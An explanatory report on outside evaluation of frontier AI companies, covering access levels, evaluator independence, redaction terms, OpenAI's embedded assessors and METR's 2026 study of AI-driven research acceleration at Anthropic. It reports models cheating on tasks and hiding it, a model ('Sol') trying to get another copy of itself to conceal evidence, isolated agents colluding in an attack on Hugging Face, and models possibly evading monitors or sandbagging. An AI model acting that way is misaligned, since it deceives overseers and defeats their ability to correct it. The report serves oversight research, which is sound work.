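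Evaluators can check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and uncovered many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

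This method works only as long as models write down what they are thinking. Penalising a model for bad thoughts in its written reasoning might teach it to leave them out, so METR took it as a good sign that OpenAI had not trained Sol this way. METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught Sol cheating and concealing what it did, and had told METR about the incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. The incidents included attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR said it might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

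Evaluators could use the developer's records of how it trained a model and what its monitoring caught to tell whether the model behaves better or its bad behavior is just better hidden. METR says that ordinary testing before release cannot determine this and that evaluators would need deep access to internal systems.

Better tasks can solve part of the problem. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update to METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which required judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays these results from MIT Technology Review. A model can't pass a human-scored task by finding a hidden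 answer file, and human scoring also addresses Witkin's complaint about automatic scoring. But it is slow, and reasonable judges may disagree. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change and said much more work was needed.

### What each kind of access adds

An evaluator who can only send requests and read the answers has black-box access. This can be enough to prove that a danger exists, since a single working attack on a realistic network shows that Tarn can carry one out. Proving that Tarn can't do it is much harder, because a failed attempt may only mean that the evaluator asked in the wrong way. If the evaluator has to wait for the public version, safeguards may hide the model's full ability, usage limits may allow too few runs, and any warning will come after the release.

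Evaluators can draw firmer conclusions when they can see the model's reasoning and test it without its safeguards. If the unprotected version of Tarn breaks into the network and the protected one refuses, the team knows that the safeguards are blocking an ability Tarn has, and can concentrate on attacking those safeguards. If the unprotected version tries hard and fails, and its reasoning shows real confusion, then Tarn probably lacks the ability, at least with those tools. Charnock and colleagues still count this as black-box access, because the evaluator sees what the model writes but not the computation behind it.

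White-box access is complete access to a model, including its weights and its activations, the numbers it produces internally as it works on a request. It lets an evaluator use gradients, which show how small changes would alter the model's output, to search systematically for inputs that defeat a safeguard. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, that is, train it a little further, to see whether an apparently missing ability appears. The result helps show what a thief could do with stolen weights. Partial access is called grey-box access.

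Even complete access to the model leaves many questions about the company open. Evaluators need documents and conversations with staff to learn whether Fellside's monitoring would notice an attack by Tarn on the company's systems, or whether managers overruled a worried researcher. Training data can show whether Tarn was trained on the test questions, and records of Fellside's own tests can show whether it reported only the best of several attempts. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on an assessment of this kind, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Readers may still be unable to check the result of an assessment with that much access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

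### Access levels for the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that have signed it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but does not say what is appropriate. It mentions three possible standards: best practice, the state of the art, and "more innovative" processes. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed an access level (AL) to match each of them:

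| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Standard in the code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | A model with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step-change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation |

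AL3 might also be suitable when technology can protect the developer's secrets during white-box testing. The match with the code's wording is the researchers' own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

The levels give companies and evaluators a shorthand they previously lacked, but the boundaries are not yet fixed. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, adopted the levels in its report *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The report puts both fine-tuning and access to a model's raw reasoning at AL2. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning in their definition of white-box access and say that black-box access sometimes includes raw reasoning. A developer could therefore promise "AL2" and provide less access than the evaluator expected.

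A single level can also hide differences between kinds of access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model, information and time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had only black-box access to the model by their definition, but OpenAI also answered METR's questions about internal matters, which is more than minimal information. Time varies separately, from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Evaluators would tell readers more by reporting all three than by giving a single level.

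### Assurance levels for whole companies

Also in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a different scale, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit of a company can justify. Such an audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. It would examine the company's staff, hardware and decisions as well as its models.

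At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, auditors need more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at its risks more broadly. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

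The levels might differ in how an auditor treats Fellside's claim that it keeps Tarn's unprotected version away from most employees. At the lowest level, the auditor might test Tarn and accept the claim as background. At AAL-2, the auditor might read the access logs and interview the engineers who manage them. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to rule out the possibility that Fellside had falsified the logs or kept another copy of the model on undisclosed computers.

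The authors say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and early trials to change this. Many of them work for groups that would carry out or benefit from such audits, including AVERI, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They therefore have an interest in recommending more auditing, which makes their admission that nobody can yet provide the upper two levels more persuasive. Without those levels, no current audit of a frontier developer can rule out a determined attempt to deceive the auditors.

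### The security objection, and ways to meet it

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before granting this much access. A model's weights can be worth a lot of money, and a thief could run them without any of the developer's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators could also use the probabilities a model assigns to words to work out its size and parts of its design. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a real cyberattack. Leaked details of how the safety filters work would help criminals. Even an honest evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally pass one developer's ideas to another.

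Hurel and colleagues sort such dangers into seven categories:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- compromised login credentials
- access that persists after it should have ended

The paper then sets these risks against six types of access, which range from sending the model requests to working with its internals, its training data or the computers that run it. A matrix gives each combination an indicative severity rating. A developer deciding whether to let an evaluator read a model's weights could look up that type of access, see which risks are most severe, and choose precautions against those first. The paper divides the precautions into technical, procedural and contractual measures and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both.

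The matrix draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and people from frontier developers. Google supported the project. The ratings are based on the participants' judgements rather than a count of past leaks, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge a gap between publicly identified risks and those that might exist. The matrix is therefore more useful for planning precautions than for estimating how likely a leak is. It covers only closed models and excludes access by government regulators.

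Other industries protect secrets during inspections, and many of their methods would work for AI evaluations. Evaluators can read sensitive documents in a room at the developer's offices, on the developer's computers, and leave without copies. The developer can screen evaluators beforehand, give them accounts that expire automatically, and record which files they open. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. None of these measures stops evaluators from remembering what they read, so the developer still has to trust them.

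Technical methods can reduce the need for trust. An evaluator can use a suitable interface to run chosen analyses of a model's internal states without holding a copy of the weights. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even while programs use it, can protect both the evaluator's and the developer's data. AVERI's test of Gemini relied on this kind of mutual privacy. Charnock and colleagues say that these tools still need to become more efficient for very large computations, and that current enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

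These precautions also take up the time of the developer's staff, who may have no experience arranging them. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard terms, so that the two sides do not have to negotiate each evaluation from scratch. They also recommend that one staff member coordinate the work. They think a leak by an evaluator is unlikely and that developers can probably manage both the security risk and the workload.

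Their case is strongest when access is limited to what the question requires. A team that wants to know whether Tarn's filters block requests for malicious code needs many queries but not the weights. A team that wants to know what a thief could do with Tarn needs to fine-tune it, but could do so on Fellside's computers. A team that wants to know whether Fellside would notice Tarn misbehaving inside the company may need logs and interviews more than access to the model. In each case the developer can withhold much without weakening the evaluation, but a developer that allows only queries cannot fairly present the result as an answer to all three questions.

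## Who chooses, pays and can edit the evaluator

An evaluator with excellent access can still mislead the public if the developer picked it for its leniency, pays it, or cuts the worst findings from its report. Independence therefore depends on who selects and pays the evaluator, who sets the scope, which of the developer's staff the evaluator can talk to, who can edit the report, what the evaluator may publish, and how people move between the two organisations. An evaluator may be free in one of these respects and tightly restricted in another.

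### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Pollution control in India provides clear evidence that such arrangements change what auditors report. In the state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment that changed this system for some plants and kept it for others. The new system assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could not choose lenient ones, and paid the auditors from a central fund. Other inspectors also repeated some of the measurements (a "back-check"), so an auditor who invented a reading risked being caught.

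Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. The auditors therefore missed at least 88% of the plants over the limit. Their readings also tended to fall just below the limit. Honest errors would have gone in both directions, so this pattern suggests that auditors picked numbers that let the plants pass.

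Duflo and colleagues found that auditors in the new system reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that were exceeding the limit. The plants then reduced their emissions. Because the experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, the results do not show how much each contributed.

AI evaluators face the same conflict of interest when a developer chooses and pays them, because the developer can replace anyone who embarrasses it. The same remedy is harder to apply to AI. Random assignment requires interchangeable auditors, and the few dozen organisations that test AI have different specialities. A back-check requires a measurement that two competent people would get the same result from. On RE-Bench, METR's score for one version of Claude Sonnet was more than twice Anthropic's, so a gap between two evaluators could come from better elicitation as easily as from dishonesty.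 The plants also had to meet a government standard, whereas developers mostly write their own thresholds. And as long as outside testing remains voluntary, a developer could refuse to admit a randomly assigned evaluator it disliked.

The experiment is therefore a good reason to expect leniency from evaluators that developers hire, but we can't use it to estimate how much. Parts of the remedy could still work, such as having a second team re-score a random sample of the first team's transcripts. This would catch careless or generous scoring without repeating the whole evaluation.

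### Selection and payment

Suppose Fellside's staff privately worry about Tarn's hacking ability. The company could invite respected biologists to test Tarn, get a reassuring report about biology, and truthfully announce that outsiders had tested it. The public would still know nothing about its hacking ability.

Developers' willingness to cooperate has influenced which models outsiders examine. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen. None covers a model from Google, Meta or xAI, although METR has studied Google's and Meta's internal models as part of a wider risk assessment.

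A developer may also choose the individual testers. OpenAI has to approve each person Transluce sends to work inside the company, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, but a company could use the same power to keep out a known critic. Written reasons for each refusal would make that harder. A regulator or other outside body could provide stronger protection by choosing from a list of qualified evaluators, as in Gujarat.

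Money can come from several places, and each brings its own pressure:

| Who pays | Example | How it could affect a finding | What would protect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer pays a fee | OpenAI's terms in 2025 | The evaluator hopes for another contract | A fee fixed in advance, over several years |
| The developer pays nothing but gives access and computing time | METR; Transluce at OpenAI | The evaluator fears losing access | A guarantee of access; a public record of refusals |
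| Donors | METR and much of Transluce's work | Donors may prefer some conclusions | Many donors, all named |
| Investors and customers | Apollo Research | The developers it tests may also buy its products | Disclosure; a ban on testing large customers |
| Government | The AI Security Institute | Ministers may change priorities or want good relations with a company | A secure budget and the freedom to publish |
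| A central fund | The Gujarat experiment | Whoever runs the fund gains influence | Random assignment and back-checks |

According to a summary by Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, OpenAI's 2025 terms offered evaluators funding or subsidised computing time and never linked payment to a favourable result. Evaluators still have the incentive that worried Thurnherr and colleagues, the need for repeat business.

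METR avoids that incentive by refusing any compensation for its evaluations. But it accepts free model access and tokens (the units companies use to meter model use) from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a company that withdrew them could disrupt METR's other work too. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), which applied to safety researchers who wanted to try unreleased models, explicitly allowed the company to review their prompts and to stop providing access.

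Evaluators that sell products face a different problem. Apollo Research may want to sell its monitoring tools to a developer it is evaluating. If Anthropic or Google DeepMind paid Transluce a significant amount for its Docent software, it would be harder to present Transluce's embedded assessment of that developer as independent.

### Scope and contact with staff

A developer can also affect the findings by narrowing what an evaluator studies. METR has published proposals for studying what goes wrong inside a developer, including whether training hides evidence of worse misbehaviour. In October 2026 it said the people running such experiments would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI then agreed to an assessment that it acknowledged in a footnote was "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

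Time also limits an evaluation's scope. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days at OpenAI, and the company later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They found that agents meant to be isolated had contacted one another and that hundreds had joined the attack. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, reports that roughly 1,200 made contact and 700 attacked. The findings embarrassed OpenAI, so a short visit can still produce a critical report. But an investigator who has two days and doesn't know whether there will be more has to start with the obvious questions and may never reach a surprising lead.

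The best practical protection is for the evaluator to set its own priorities within an agreed area and to tell readers what the company refused. In its work at OpenAI, Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

Conversations with staff matter because documents often leave out what is common knowledge among employees. At OpenAI, Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo establishes it by other means.

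Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system stopped recording for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs or, if it had no access to them, ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so publicly and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not report what the engineer said.

The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer can be wrong and a company should not have to answer for gossip. But it also gives OpenAI advance notice of what its employees have revealed, so employees who expect this may keep quiet. Letting employees talk privately with evaluators, and promising not to punish them for it, would reduce the problem. Evaluators could still check each claim before publishing it.

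### Editing rights and freedom to publish

Most developers want a redaction right, the contractual power to remove non-public information from an evaluator's published report. This can keep the report from revealing trade secrets or explaining how to defeat a safeguard. But if the right is broad, a developer could delete the evidence and leave the conclusion in place, so readers would have to trust the evaluator much as they would otherwise have to trust the company.

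METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines possible rogue deployments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided what non-public information about itself METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. This gave METR more editorial freedom than some earlier agreements, which required it to submit its reports for review and approval.

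Two of the terms could still have distorted the report. First, a company could leave unannounced at any time before it approved the disclosures. If five companies had joined and the one with the most alarming evidence had left, readers would have seen a report on the other four without knowing that a fifth had taken part. Second, METR disclosed redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it called that judgement subjective. It said that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without any note of the removal.

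METR also acknowledged pressures that did not come from any contract. It depends on good relationships with the companies, and this affected how hard it argued over redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that they were wrong. But readers cannot learn from the report which of the four companies was most at risk, partly because METR needs to stay on good terms with them.

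The terms of other projects have been both stricter and looser:

| Project | Length | What the company could keep out of the public report | Whether the evaluator could tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | One month | Any non-public information about itself | Yes, but it did so only when it judged the redactions highly relevant |
| METR and Redwood Research's test of OpenAI's monitoring | Three weeks | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive details within it | No |
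| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Yes, including how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Yes, if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The test of OpenAI's monitoring, which ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026, had the most restrictive terms of the four. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood could not say what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected more openness in future. Apollo and Transluce obtained better terms by this measure a few months later.

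Developers may also want to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that would give a company time to fix problems before the report came out. Such a delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but less sense for a finding that the company's tests can't detect deception, because nobody can exploit that finding in the same way and the public may need it before the model goes on sale. A fixed deadline would stop a developer from prolonging repairs until after release.

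METR works with several competitors, so it must also avoid carrying one company's secrets to another. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. In the test of OpenAI's monitoring, the two researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. Such precautions protect secrets without giving the developer any say over the conclusions.

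### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced the first phase of its embedded assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

| Assessor | What it will study | Access | Main limits |
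|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI approves staff contacts and can withhold material on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help find and fix faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
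| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts | Saved copies of the model from that run, records of its behaviour, and what the monitors flagged | One training run; a further test of monitoring has only preliminary agreement |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Selected tests, many transcripts and a handful of models, with their raw reasoning | Six weeks, and no publication about internal-only models |

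Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The fourth claim supports the second and third, because a clean record in tests and internal use would be much less reassuring if a model could plan sabotage without leaving a trace in its reasoning. Apollo plans two reports, each with a list of questions that Apollo could not answer.

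OpenAI chose the training run that METR will examine, but METR will decide what to look for and how. METR could find failures that OpenAI's tests missed, but it can't tell whether a different run went worse.

Transluce will check the tests themselves, which is useful because a developer that relies on a weak test for deception may repeat the mistake with every model. The work starts in early December, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. If they disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full report.

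The committee could therefore learn about a danger in a model used only inside the company, while the public could not. That is better than telling no one, but the agreement keeps results on these models private even though agents inside OpenAI caused the Hugging Face incident.

Goodfire's role is the least like an auditor's. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main task is to help OpenAI improve its models, which Mowshowitz writes looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire rejected the idea. OpenAI will probably benefit from the help, but Goodfire's findings are better read as a consultant's than as a critic's.

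The programme is also narrower than the plan OpenAI published in September. In that plan, OpenAI asked outsiders to examine its safety cases (structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity) for training, internal use and public release. It also asked them to test whether jailbreaks could defeat the safeguards against help with hacking and biological weapons. The programme's first phase concentrates on training and internal use.

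### "Employee-like access"

In September, Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Six days after his promise, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and also people from METR, Transluce and AVERI, who would benefit if developers accepted the terms. The signatories want developers to:

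- use evaluators that have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer and no payment that depends on the findings
- embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree
- allow publication, with redactions only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property
- protect evaluators from lawsuits and loss of funding in retaliation for unwelcome findings
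- give them the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, except to customers' data

OpenAI's programme comes closest to meeting the condition on using several organisations. It partly meets the condition on publication, because assessors can describe the effect of redactions but Transluce can't publish anything about internal-only models. It clearly falls short on access, and Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

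Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the scopes of the assessments were very narrow and that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She also said that none of them could read Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's staff use. Slack access matters because old messages might contain a researcher's unanswered warning that evaluators would not know to ask about in an interview.

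Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of the investigation and can give each assessor different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" and said the company wanted to retreat from it quietly. He may have a grievance, but he knew the subject unusually well because he was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

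OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and the attestation process lets them confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

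Both sides can be right about the facts. The assessors will probably see more of OpenAI's training and monitoring than outsiders usually have, and no law forced the company to admit them. But Altman promised access like an employee's, and the assessors can speak only to approved staff and cannot read staff messages. The argument that standards do not exist has weakened, because the Forum had published a set two months earlier. OpenAI was free to reject those standards, but it could have explained which ones it considered unreasonable.

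### Anthropic, Google and the others

Anthropic had some experience with embedded evaluators before its September pledge. According to METR, a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. METR later had a much longer stay at Anthropic for an assessment, in which the main dispute was over redactions. Accenture, Anthropic's first partner under the pledge, is much larger than any of the nonprofits and can offer more staff. Whether a consulting firm meets the Forum's first condition depends on what else it sells to Anthropic or buys from it.

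AVERI's test of Gemini with hidden prompts, Google's best-known arrangement with an outside evaluator, came before the September promises. According to MINT Research, three Google DeepMind researchers wrote that hiding the prompts would matter most for hacking tests and evaluations by government bodies. Hiding prompts protects a test from the company, which is a different purpose from embedding an evaluator to learn how the company behaves.

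The Forum's signatories also cite posts by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as calls for embedded evaluators. Much less is public about what those three companies have done since. xAI and Microsoft did not take part in the Frontier Risk Report, although Google and Meta did.

### The charge that evaluators and developers are too close

Some people distrust the leading evaluators whatever the terms of their contracts. Critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to the companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and devotes much of its effort to reducing risks from AI. Curi notes that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.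 Curi also cites an Anthropic employee who left to join METR. Open Philanthropy, which has long supported causes popular with effective altruists, gave Apollo Research an early grant.

These ties could bias a report in opposite directions. An evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI, or has friends there, may judge it too leniently, while one who joined the field because they believe AI could kill everyone may see danger in weak evidence. Critics who make both charges can't predict whether METR will understate or overstate the danger, and its record does not settle the question. METR has published uncomfortable findings about OpenAI's agents, but has also concluded that several models posed no drastic new danger.

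METR points out that it refuses developers' money and says that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR also tries to reduce conflicts and discloses any remaining ones in its reports. The argument that people from the developers make good evaluators also has some force, since an outsider who has never seen a training run may not know which records to ask for.

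The timing of Christiano's appointment dispels the suspicion that one spouse was investigating a company the other helped to govern. It doesn't rule out that either of them expected the appointment, which outsiders can't easily check. Rules can help by requiring evaluators to step aside from work on a company where a close relative holds a senior position, and to wait for a set period before taking a job with a company they have assessed. OpenAI's protocols for its new programme have a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

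Replacing the current evaluators with people from outside the network would create other conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients and has few obvious links to effective altruism, but it depends on its clients for income. Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rivals would have the skill to do this and no wish to flatter each other, but they would have a motive to exaggerate faults and copy what they saw.

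Such outsiders would be more useful checking the existing evaluators' work. If METR concludes that a model did not try to evade its monitors, a team with different funders and no former colleagues at the company could read a random sample of the same records. Friendship or shared beliefs could not easily explain agreement between the two teams. But the developer would have to let the second team see the records, and at present it can refuse.

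## A worked case: METR's assessment of Anthropic in 2026

In autumn 2026, METR finished an eleven-week study at Anthropic of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's safety framework contains a threshold for this. In its August risk report, the company had described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". On 5 November, METR published an assessment of the acceleration and a separate review of Anthropic's August claims.

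### The threshold

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes recursive self-improvement (RSI). A developer whose AI does much of its research may get its next model sooner. That model can do even more of the research, so the one after it arrives sooner still. Staff then have less time to check each model before it starts helping to build the next.

Anthropic's threshold is meant as an early warning. The company reaches it when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains that by then, Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor all of its internal AI development.

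### Ways to measure two years of progress in one

The simplest method is to ask the staff, and Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

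Later informal Slack polls produced much higher figures. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company.

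Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code, and AI makes her coding ten times faster. Ten hours of work now take five and a half, so she is about 1.8 times as fast overall. The company may gain less if she then has to wait for a free computer to run her experiment.

Counting output has a similar problem. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued from this that if each line of code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity rather than quality.

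Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The figure doesn't measure speed, since Claude could lead a quarter of the work without doing it any faster than people would.

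METR's main measurement instead tracked how quickly the models themselves improved. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. If a developer's best score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20, it makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. This measurement matches the threshold most closely because it measures progress directly, but it doesn't show how much of the acceleration AI caused, so METR needed other evidence for that.

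### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Together they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it could see. It included:

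- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and what the agents spent on them
- records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models over time, and how much computing power it used in each area
- headcount, and which members of staff had contributed to which advances
- code volume, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys by team
- internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously
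- Anthropic's own analyses of the questions METR was studying

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The two sides had agreed in advance on a wide range of subjects that excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR still called the access unprecedented.

The scores for unreleased models were especially important. Anthropic had finished training three models between July and October, which METR's report calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Mowshowitz thinks that, with these models included, one can no longer argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He writes that someone who looked only at public models could make that argument. Outsiders working from public data could not have compared the public and internal models.

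METR depended on Anthropic's help to interpret what it saw. It worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers it believed were the company's best informed on measuring the acceleration. They collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. Their help probably prevented many misunderstandings, but it also means that Anthropic employees prepared part of the evidence about their own company. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions.

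### The estimate of 1.9

METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That figure comes from one analysis of one index. METR also judged, from everything its staff had seen, that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project shared this view, although they still disagreed among themselves.

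Other analyses gave different results:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, including the newest unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest models | 1.7 times |
| AECI, across METR's alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
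| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) |

The range of 1.1 to 2.9 matters because it shows how much the estimate depends on the method. The main confidence interval accounts for noise in the data but assumes that the chosen method is right. At least one of the alternatives METR tried produced almost no acceleration, so the true figure could be lower than 1.5, the bottom of the main interval.

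Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later improvement look bigger than it was and would be a reason to lower the main estimate. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which could make the comparison misleading. In that case, the 1.4 should get less weight.

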